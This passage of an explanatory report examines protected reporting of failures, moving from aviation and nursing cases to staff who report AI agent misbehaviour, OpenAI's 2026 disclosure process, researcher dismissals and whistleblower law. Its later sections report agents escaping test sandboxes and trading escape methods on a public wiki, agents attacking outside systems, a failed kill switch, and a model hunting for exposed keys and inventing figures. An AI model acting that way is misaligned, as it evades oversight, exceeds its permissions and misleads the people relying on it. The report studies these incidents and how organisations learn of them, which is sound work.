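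NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system began and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. According to the FAA, confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management as of 2021. That wouldn't account for a leak that nobody noticed, but a 45-year record is more persuasive than any new policy.

The protection also doesn't have to be total. At congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980 on a plan to change the system, critics warned that removing immunity would harm safety. The number of reports has grown enormously under today's limited waiver, though more flights, online forms and the reports that airlines now forward electronically would also have raised it.

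### When employer, union and regulator decide together

An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) covers the staff of one company, such as an airline or a repair station. The employer, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and each appoints one member of a review committee. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets the rules.

Suppose a mechanic realises after his shift that he skipped a required inspection. He reports it to the company's programme manager, who can remove his name before passing the report to the committee that reviews it. Since 2018, US law has presumed that such a report is acceptable. The committee can still exclude it if he was reckless, broke the rule knowingly, or keeps making a mistake that the programme has already tried to correct. It must exclude reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification.

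The committee decides by consensus, meaning that each member can accept the decision even if it isn't their first choice. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides. The mechanic may have to do some retraining, which shouldn't appear in his personnel file. If he completes it, the FAA takes no action against him.

The committee can also recommend that the company make changes, such as a clearer inspection checklist. The company may refuse, but the programme manager has to record the reason. This rule would suit agent failures well, because a clerk whose suggestion is refused could at least find out why.

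The company normally can't use the mechanic's report to start or support discipline, even if the committee excludes it. But it can discipline him using evidence it obtained independently. It can also use the report itself if the committee excludes it for crime, alcohol, drugs or falsification.

Pilots and airlines have fought over these limits. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) counted 73 participating airlines. Delta's pilots had left their programme in December 2006 and returned only in January 2009. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways had also left. They objected to how the airlines treated pilots who had reported, and many saw extra test flights and simulator training as punishment, although the auditors considered them legitimate corrective measures. An employer that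 intends to retrain people after they report should say so in its promise.

The audit began with an FAA inspector's complaint about a death. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported it within 24 hours, the committee accepted their report, and the pilots received letters of warning. The inspector thought they had been reckless. The FAA's member of the committee had once flown for the pilots' airline, and later passed the airline confidential information about the complaint.

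The auditors argued that the programme shouldn't accept reports of accidents, since investigators examine those anyway and the point is to hear about things that would otherwise stay hidden. This makes sense for gathering information but is less convincing for building trust, because employees can't always tell when they make a mistake whether it will end in an accident. The 2020 rules don't list accidents among the exclusions.

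### Have these systems made flying safer?

Reporting probably reduces accidents, but nobody has measured by how much. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Vijayan reports one accident for every 456,000 commercial flights a decade ago and one for every 810,000 in the latest five-year average, and credits reporting as one of the most important tools. Aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also changed over that period, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reporting.

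There is better evidence that the reports lead to repairs. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, an FAA office found that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern. NASA has no authority to correct anything, so the alerts depend on someone else to check the hazard and fix it.

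The evidence for company programmes is more limited. Sandia Laboratories did an early study, described in the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, but only one airline's pilots had a programme at the time, and the study looked mainly at how the committee reached decisions. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General said that airlines found the programmes highly beneficial. It also found that the same problems, such as altitude mistakes, came up quarter after quarter with the same proposed fixes, and that the FAA wasn't analysing the reports for national trends.

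More recent figures are hard to interpret because reports can fall without safety improving. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a shared reporting programme for smaller operators, and its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June of that year. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that the weather or better safety might explain the fall, but says that people may simply have been reporting less.

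These systems can get large numbers of people to report their own mistakes, and some of the reports lead to repairs. It is reasonable to infer that the systems also prevent accidents, and the best support for this comes from cases like the near miss before the TWA crash.

### What an employer can't promise

RaDonda Vaught was a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In December 2017 she went to fetch Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient about to have a scan. She couldn't find it in the electronic medicine cabinet, which listed it under its generic name. She used an override to reach more drugs, took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and injected it. Murphey died the next day.

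Vaught told the hospital what she had done as soon as the mistake came to light. The hospital fired her in January 2018, settled privately with the family, and didn't report the error to regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip later that year. State health officials at first took no action against her licence, but prosecutors charged her in February 2019 and the nursing board revoked the licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge gave her three years' probation.

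Prosecutors pointed out that Vaught had missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap. Her lawyers replied that overrides were routine at the hospital. The lead state investigator testified that the hospital bore a heavy burden of responsibility, but prosecutors charged only her. People can reasonably disagree about how careless she was, but a nurse who followed the case could easily conclude that honesty had gained Vaught nothing.

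Neither aviation system would clearly have protected Vaught. NASA passes on reports of accidents with the names attached. A company programme binds the FAA and the employer, but not a local prosecutor, who hasn't signed the agreement. The El Paso pilots also reported a death and fared far better than Vaught, partly because the authorities in their case chose not to pursue it further.

Nursing organisations warned that the conviction would make nurses hide mistakes. That's plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect reliably. Counting reports wouldn't be enough to show it, and because the story was national news, researchers would struggle to find unaffected hospitals for comparison.

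People who supervise automated systems face a similar risk. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* notes that the official investigation documented problems with the design, Uber's safety culture and regulation, which got little attention afterwards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for somebody in this position, who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

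Most agent failures are more likely to lead to a lawsuit, a regulator's inquiry or a customer's complaint than to a prosecution. If the refund agent leaks customers' addresses, a British shop may have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours. A court may order the shop to hand over its internal reports, and a large client may demand that the shop take a particular employee off its work. The shop can promise to pay for independent legal advice for the clerk, to give her name to outsiders only when the law requires it, and not to discipline her. It should explain the limits of this protection before she writes anything down.

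A legislature can promise more, as Kentucky's did in 2024 when it gave health workers immunity from criminal charges over medical errors, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Even under that law, a nurse in Vaught's position might have to argue about whether an exception applied.

### Anonymous, confidential or named?

An anonymous report reaches the organisation without the reporter's name. With a confidential report, someone knows the name and keeps it from everyone else. With a named report, the people who act on it know who made it.

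| Type | Protection | Follow-up | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Strong, unless the details give the reporter away | Difficult, because nobody can ask a question or thank the reporter | Good for warning about a powerful manager, but often too vague to reproduce a failure |
| Confidential | As good as the person who holds the name, and open to a court order | The person who holds the name can pass questions and answers along | Usually the best choice for finding a cause |
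| Named | Depends entirely on the rule against punishment | Easy | Full detail and credit at appraisal, though people may leave out their own mistakes |

NASA's system is confidential for the first few days, when an analyst can still phone the pilot. After that it is anonymous, and nobody at NASA can identify the pilot. The shop could do the same. It could also copy the strip by having the recipient give each clerk a dated receipt with a code on it and then delete the name. A clerk who wanted credit for the report at her appraisal, or needed protection later, could show the receipt. Otherwise nobody would know that she had filed a report.

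### When the log identifies the reporter

Removing a reporter's name doesn't guarantee anonymity. If the recipient deletes the clerk's name from the report of the £90 kettle refund, anyone who can search the agent's log for a £90 refund that morning can still find the account that corrected it. The recipient can't leave out the amount or the customer's exact message, because the engineer needs both to reproduce the failure. In a team of three, colleagues would probably guess who reported it even without the log.

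An agent's log also weakens the usual promise not to use a report against its author. Under a company reporting programme in aviation, an airline may still punish a pilot using evidence it found independently. An agent's log is independent evidence of nearly everything the agent did, so a shop that promised only to ignore the clerk's report could use the log to discipline her for the same failure.

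The shop should therefore protect the clerk from discipline over the failure itself, even if it has other evidence of what happened. The FAA's waiver already applies even when the agency finds the violation in its own records. The shop could set a deadline, such as five working days, and still accept a report after an automatic alarm has gone off. Some clerks would then report only because they expected to be caught, but their accounts would still explain things that the log doesn't.

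Airlines have had to solve a similar problem with flight recorders. If an airline has an approved programme for studying routine flight data, an FAA rule bars the agency from using those data to punish the crew, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Often only a gatekeeper, typically chosen by the pilots' union, can connect a flight to its crew. At the shop, a gatekeeper could replace account names with codes before engineers see the log. A manager who wanted the clerk's name would need written approval from two people outside the team, and the clerk would hear about the request.

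Turning reports into lasting, machine-readable records for AI systems adds to the problem, since people may be less candid when their names are attached. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* raises this worry about its own proposal to record failures in a structured form so that an agent can learn where its instructions stop working. If staff stop reporting, the collection stops growing, and the company may think it has found every kind of failure. The paper calls this "silence-induced false stability".

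Many staff might not care how long a record of a minor mistake lasts, but the paper raises an easy remedy for discussion, which is to keep the account of what happened separate from the lesson. The agent needs the instruction to ask which order a customer means, but not the name of whoever was on shift when it guessed wrong.

### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues argue that a culture can't be installed like an operating system, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey's criticism of engineers who treat it that way. In their view, a culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but that works only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss. They also warn that reporting forms and official critics can become rituals. Experiments on groups have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when everybody knows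 the dissent isn't sincere.

Vijayan's interviews support the warning. Fourteen of the 15 laboratory workers had a reporting system, and in most cases people avoided it. Two supervisors had done better, though not through rules alone. One got a team to report routinely, but members took two or three years to stop seeing a report as something negative. The other built a blame-free section, but elsewhere in the institution reports could still hurt people's performance evaluations.

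The case for putting rules before culture is that staff can read the rules, which stay in place when a forgiving manager leaves. A new clerk doesn't know whether the shop's managers are forgiving, but she can check who receives reports, whether that person can discipline her, and what the exclusions are. American pilots didn't have to trust the FAA to be lenient in 1976, because NASA held the names of those who reported.

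The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kroll and colleagues want protected reporting and consequences for ignoring documented hazards, and they say that letting people raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. They object to adopting a procedure and assuming the culture will follow. An employer should write the rules first, because it can do that this month, and then expect to spend a couple of years showing that it will follow them.

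According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, leaders who talk about shared responsibility and also control the account of a failure can use that talk to hide their own part in it. A promise of protection for the clerk shouldn't also cover the director who removed the weekend shift.

### What carries over to an ordinary firm

Aviation had several advantages that the online shop lacks. The FAA can take away a pilot's licence, so its promise not to is valuable. A clerk has no licence, and the employer who wants her report is also the one who can fire her. Pilots are on board if the plane crashes, whereas a clerk loses nothing when the agent overpays a stranger. Aviation's rules also have legal force, while a company can rewrite its policy next month.

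The shop can still build rough substitutes. Somebody outside the clerks' line of management should receive reports, perhaps an outside firm. A committee could include a manager, a representative elected by the clerks, and an outsider with the deciding vote. The promise should go into employment contracts, and any change should apply only to later failures. It could read:

*If you report an agent failure within five working days, we will not discipline you for it or count it against you at appraisal, even if we learn about it some other way. This does not cover deliberate harm, knowingly ignoring a serious risk, or lying in the report. The committee decides whether an exception applies. We may ask you to retrain. We cannot control what courts, regulators or customers do, but we will pay for independent legal advice.*

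A small firm may be unable to hide who filed a report, however careful it is. It could join a shared programme like the Air Charter Safety Foundation's, whose 292 members filed an average of about four reports each in the first half of 2025. A trade association could collect reports about agents in the same way. Many firms use the same few models, so a report that one firm's agent issued a strange refund might warn another firm before its agent makes the same mistake, much as the near miss at Dulles could have warned TWA.

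Even with these substitutes, an organisation still needs to show that it will protect someone whose report has hurt it. Sooner or later a clerk will report something that loses the shop an important client, the client will ask whether she still works there, and her colleagues will pay close attention to the answer.

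## What happened when AI laboratories asked staff to report agent misbehaviour?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that any employee could flag misbehaviour by its models, and that it would publish many of the cases within days. About two weeks later it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and say their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. The published evidence doesn't show who is right. Most of OpenAI's staff probably can't tell either, which is a problem because the reporting process depends on their trust.

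### The warnings before July 2026

Months before agents attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next also published the Times report under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

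The employees are anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report that it had watched these tests less closely than other work, which strongly supports the substance of the warning. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that OpenAI takes concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He didn't dispute the emails in the remarks it quoted.

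The two employees warned the people who could act about a gap that turned out to matter, so fear doesn't explain what went wrong. An extra reporting channel would have added little, since the warning had already arrived. It would have helped more to require a written reason for rejecting the warning, or to let the employees appeal to somebody who wasn't worried about the release date. Employees also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. People whose warnings are treated this way may reasonably conclude that reporting is futile.

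Outsiders who reported security faults had a similar experience, according to DT Next. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's security chief wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September another group's report stalled in the official bug bounty programme until one of the group's analysts contacted friends at the company, an option a new employee might not have.

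Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of tests and attacked outside systems, but far more is publicly known about how OpenAI handled its staff's reports.

### The agents on the German wiki

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in a decade when OpenAI's agents started writing on it on 24 May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes what outside researchers later reconstructed from the edit history. The agents were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways of getting out of their isolated test systems. They made roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

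Someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco visited the wiki on 21 June, browsing as a person would. The edits stopped the next day. This suggests that an employee noticed the problem and that somebody at OpenAI stopped the agents, but it doesn't show who knew or what they told their managers.

OpenAI didn't publicly acknowledge the episode until 5 September, a day after the researchers published their findings. Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face incident. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity but met resistance from others, including legal advisers. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes OpenAI's reply that claims its legal team discouraged an investigation "are false".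 OpenAI added that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

The company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers want, as a research question. It wrote up such behaviour in research publications, including the documents it releases with new models, and it thought the wiki resembled cases it had already described. The Hugging Face attack had gone through the usual security incident response because it compromised two companies' systems.

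The distinction is real, since nobody seems to have lost data on the wiki. But the category a company chooses also determines who hears about a failure and how soon. Companies normally have someone on call for security incidents and a list of people to notify, whereas a research finding can wait for the next publication. In June, a wiki moderator who was deleting the agents' posts would have liked to know where they came from. OpenAI's security staff would presumably have wanted to know that agents were exchanging escape methods three weeks before other agents escaped from a test.

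Classifying a failure by what the agent touched would be safer. If the agent wrote to somebody else's website, the site's owner should hear about it, even if it happened during an experiment.

### The process of 16 September

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the process that OpenAI announced eleven days after acknowledging the wiki. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misbehaviour, and the safety and alignment teams review it. Each case then goes on one of three tracks:

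| Track | Time limit for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer, with no fixed limit reported |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, though legal or security obligations can delay the details. If the reviewers decide against disclosing a case, an employee who disagrees can take it to senior leaders.

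Unusually, this process turns an internal report into a public one. If OpenAI keeps to the deadlines, staff will be able to see that their reports have an effect, which is a good way to counter the belief that reporting is futile. The process started with six incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model searched public code on GitHub for other people's exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it isn't sure how much an incident matters.

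However, the deadlines may not help with the cases that matter most. If an employee had flagged the wiki on 22 June, the middle track would have required OpenAI to publish by about 9 July, two days before its agents began to attack Hugging Face. But the wiki belonged to a third party, so the case that led OpenAI to promise new rules could well have gone on the slow track, which has no deadline.

The appeal goes to senior leaders, but the employees who wrote the emails had already gone to top executives. An appeal to the board's safety committee or to an outsider would be more convincing.

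The announcement dealt mainly with disclosure, so protection for anyone who flags a case depends on an older document, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It bans retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating them. Staff can report anonymously through a service called the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it can't see the data that would identify them. They can also go to an outside authority without telling the company.

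AIWI, the non-profit that surveys AI developers' staff, counts a separate category for AI safety concerns and the deadlines among the policy's improvements. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and for some kinds of concern check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. But the policy lists these steps under reports of misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to follow up and tell the employee when the review has ended.

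A misconduct report leads to an investigation with interviews and findings, while a safety concern leads to a review that the policy says is "not considered a formal investigation". Reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The executives' decision to carry on after the emailed warnings might have passed that test, since they had the information.

Compared with the conditions for a believable promise set out earlier, the policy has three gaps:

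- **It protects the report but not the mistake.** An engineer who reports that an agent escaped from a test she had set up badly is safe from retaliation for saying so. Nothing in the policy stops OpenAI from disciplining her for the set-up.
- **People who receive reports may also investigate staff.** The policy lists the Global Security Investigations team as one place to report misconduct. The same team later questioned the three researchers.
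- **A ban on looking for anonymous reporters has gone from the main text.** An earlier version of the policy, OpenAI (2024), prohibited staff from trying to find out who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. The ban may survive in an internal handbook, but it would reassure people more in the document they are likely to read.

OpenAI has one good example of listening to staff when doing so hurt its business. On 28 September it said it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to DT Next. The company was under intense public pressure by then, so ignoring the researchers would have hurt it too. Staff can still see from the decision that raising a concern can stop a release.

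### The dismissals of 1 October

Three days after that announcement, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

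On 8 October the three published a letter urging OpenAI's safety leadership to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, honour the company's promise to bring in outside evaluators, and let staff keep talking to safety researchers elsewhere. They also warned that their abrupt dismissal was discouraging others from speaking. OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

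A later Wall Street Journal report, also published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of the events before the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source, and its investigators suspected that the three had told Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, about the company's model designs. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

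METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. Balesni says that OpenAI had also authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. The two sides disagree about most of the rest:

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers and Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator | For being outspoken about safety or working with outsiders |
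| Did they leak anything? | It hasn't published any evidence | They deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source |
| Was using Signal wrong? | It hadn't approved Signal, but that wasn't the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice |
| What did Wang do? | It had no problem with her access to an executive's email | OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened that email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

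Critics underrate parts of OpenAI's case. The January policy, which predates the dispute, listed "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" as an example of misconduct. A company also has good reason to protect the designs of unreleased models. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't read them and the researchers can't produce them to clear their names.

OpenAI's handling of the case is harder to defend. Korbak says the company gave him its reasons only verbally, with no details of what he had said to METR. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The legal reasons employers often have for not discussing a dismissal in public don't apply to telling the person dismissed. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees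 question the company's commitment to safety*.

Wang says she had asked nearly a year earlier for her access to the executive's inbox to be removed, that the company never removed it, and that she reported her mistake straight away. If her account is complete, she did what a good reporting policy asks and lost her job. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but her former colleagues don't know of any.

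Even Balesni isn't certain of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it had been "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people after a difficult summer.

The dismissals could silence even staff who think OpenAI is probably telling the truth. In the earlier model of an employee's decision, which uses invented numbers, an employee who puts the chance of blame at 10% reports a failure and one who puts it at 15% keeps quiet. A slightly higher estimate of the risk is therefore enough to stop someone near the threshold from reporting.

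Employees may also remember earlier dismissals. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company's stated reason was that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. These cases don't prove retaliation, because people who raise safety concerns can also break rules, but in each case staff had to rely on someone else's account of why the person was dismissed.

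An employer could agree in advance that if it dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety concern, an outsider will review the evidence in confidence and report whether it supports the stated reason. This would let OpenAI protect its secrets and give its staff more information than two conflicting posts on X.

### A resignation over speed

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left after more than three years and published an essay in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI guarantees failures by fixing safety problems only after they appear. His examples were the Hugging Face incident and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the essay, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed to push for a fundamental change, but found this nearly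 impossible because the company was moving so fast.

Robinson's complaint resembles the one in the emails. He doesn't seem to have been afraid to speak up, but he came to think that doing so inside the company wouldn't change enough. Other former colleagues may disagree with his strong view of OpenAI's approach.

OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism, though not in response to Robinson. Pusateri told The New York Times that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that models had improved faster than OpenAI expected, but that it could also change some things internally.

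### Do outside evaluators make it safer to speak?

An outside evaluator such as METR can't discipline an employee, which makes it a promising place to report a failure. It can also look through records itself, and staying silent is riskier for an employee who expects it to find the failure in the logs anyway. If the evaluator publishes a finding, managers will find it harder to ignore.

But a conversation with an outsider can also look like a leak. Korbak said of his dismissal, "Talking to METR was my job." People at OpenAI had already disagreed about the scope of METR's work. Hindustan Times reports that Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't see enough. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites reporting that OpenAI dictated the terms of the audit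 and limited it to one week of data. An employee who helps an evaluator look beyond agreed limits is taking a risk, even if they think the limits are wrong.

The evaluator, METR, can't do much to protect him. It declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It may have had good reasons, but it also relies on the laboratories for access, and defending a dismissed employee could put that access at risk. According to The Hans India, Wang wrote on X that she worried staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on.

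Anthropic has tried to set clearer limits. In October it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems. It told employees they should share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). This is a big improvement on leaving people to guess, because an employee who tells METR about a failed test can point to the company's instruction to share information.

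However, the exception covers the same kind of information that was at issue at OpenAI. OpenAI's investigators suspected a leak about model designs, and the researchers' main worry was that new designs would make models harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same worry would need to explain it to METR without describing the design. She might misjudge what she can say, so she needs someone she can ask first and a promise that she won't be fired for an honest mistake.

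Anthropic's rules for internal reports were narrower than OpenAI's. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety commitment, let staff anonymously notify the officer in charge of the policy if they thought Anthropic was breaking it. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way of reaching the board if the complaint was about that officer. The route to the board addresses a weakness in OpenAI's appeal to senior leaders. But an agent can misbehave without anyone breaking the policy, and it isn't clear that staff could use this process to report such a failure. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so these terms may have changed.

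In October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which staff from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

Koch (2026) draws a harsher conclusion in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. All three support AI whistleblowers. Their argument assumes that contact with evaluators was the real reason for the dismissals, but OpenAI told NPR that the violations went further. Still, they are right that under a voluntary system a laboratory decides what the evaluator sees, and may also decide which of its employees went too far in helping.

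On balance, evaluators probably make reporting safer if the employer has put in writing which topics staff may discuss, which channel to use, and who decides in doubtful cases. Without those rules, the people who work most closely with an evaluator may be the most exposed. Korbak has asked for such rules.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually cover only certain kinds of wrongdoing, which leaves out much of what worries staff at AI laboratories. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former AI laboratory staff then wrote an open letter saying that existing protections didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

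The table compares the two main laws that now apply to AI with the most relevant federal proposal.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Agent failures outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of companies that train the largest models, if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Deleted files, false statements to users, and escapes from tests that threaten nothing on a catastrophic scale |
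| The EU whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | Misbehaviour that breaks none of those laws, however strange |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond properly to a specific danger | Everything, until Congress passes it; after that, ordinary errors that endanger nobody |

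SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must give covered staff an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the company's response. They must also normally inform their officers and directors of the reports at least once a quarter. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days, which is close to the monthly requirement, but only for misconduct reports.

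SB 53 protects people who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells one about a failure can't count on the Act's protection, even if the failure is serious enough to qualify. Contractors aren't covered, and neither are many engineers who might see an agent misbehave while doing some other job.

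SB 53 does help employees challenge pretexts for dismissal. If an employee can show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The EU directive also moves the burden of proof to the employer. Under either rule, though, a court could take years to decide why the employee was dismissed, and colleagues will have drawn their own conclusions long before that.

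An unusual failure like the wiki incident can fall outside these laws. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover it. OpenAI has also signed an EU code of practice that gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an abandoned wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. Reports under the code go to regulators, not the public.

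An employee in the EU who told a journalist about such a case would have even less protection. According to OpenAI's summary, the directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for example when an employee has already reported a breach and nobody acted in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. The directive would also offer little to an employee in San Francisco, whose dismissal falls under American law.

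Congress has been slow to fill the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

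Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to report safety incidents and let independent organisations review them. The office of one of its sponsors says the act would also put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Staff could therefore gain a stronger duty to report incidents but lose some of SB 53's protection, depending on the final text.

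These AI laws would give the online shop's clerk little protection. If the shop were in the EU and the refund agent sent one customer's address to another, she might be reporting a breach of data protection law, which the directive covers. But paying a customer £75 too much for a kettle breaks no law of that kind, so if she reported that, she would be protected only by her contract and whatever her employer had promised.
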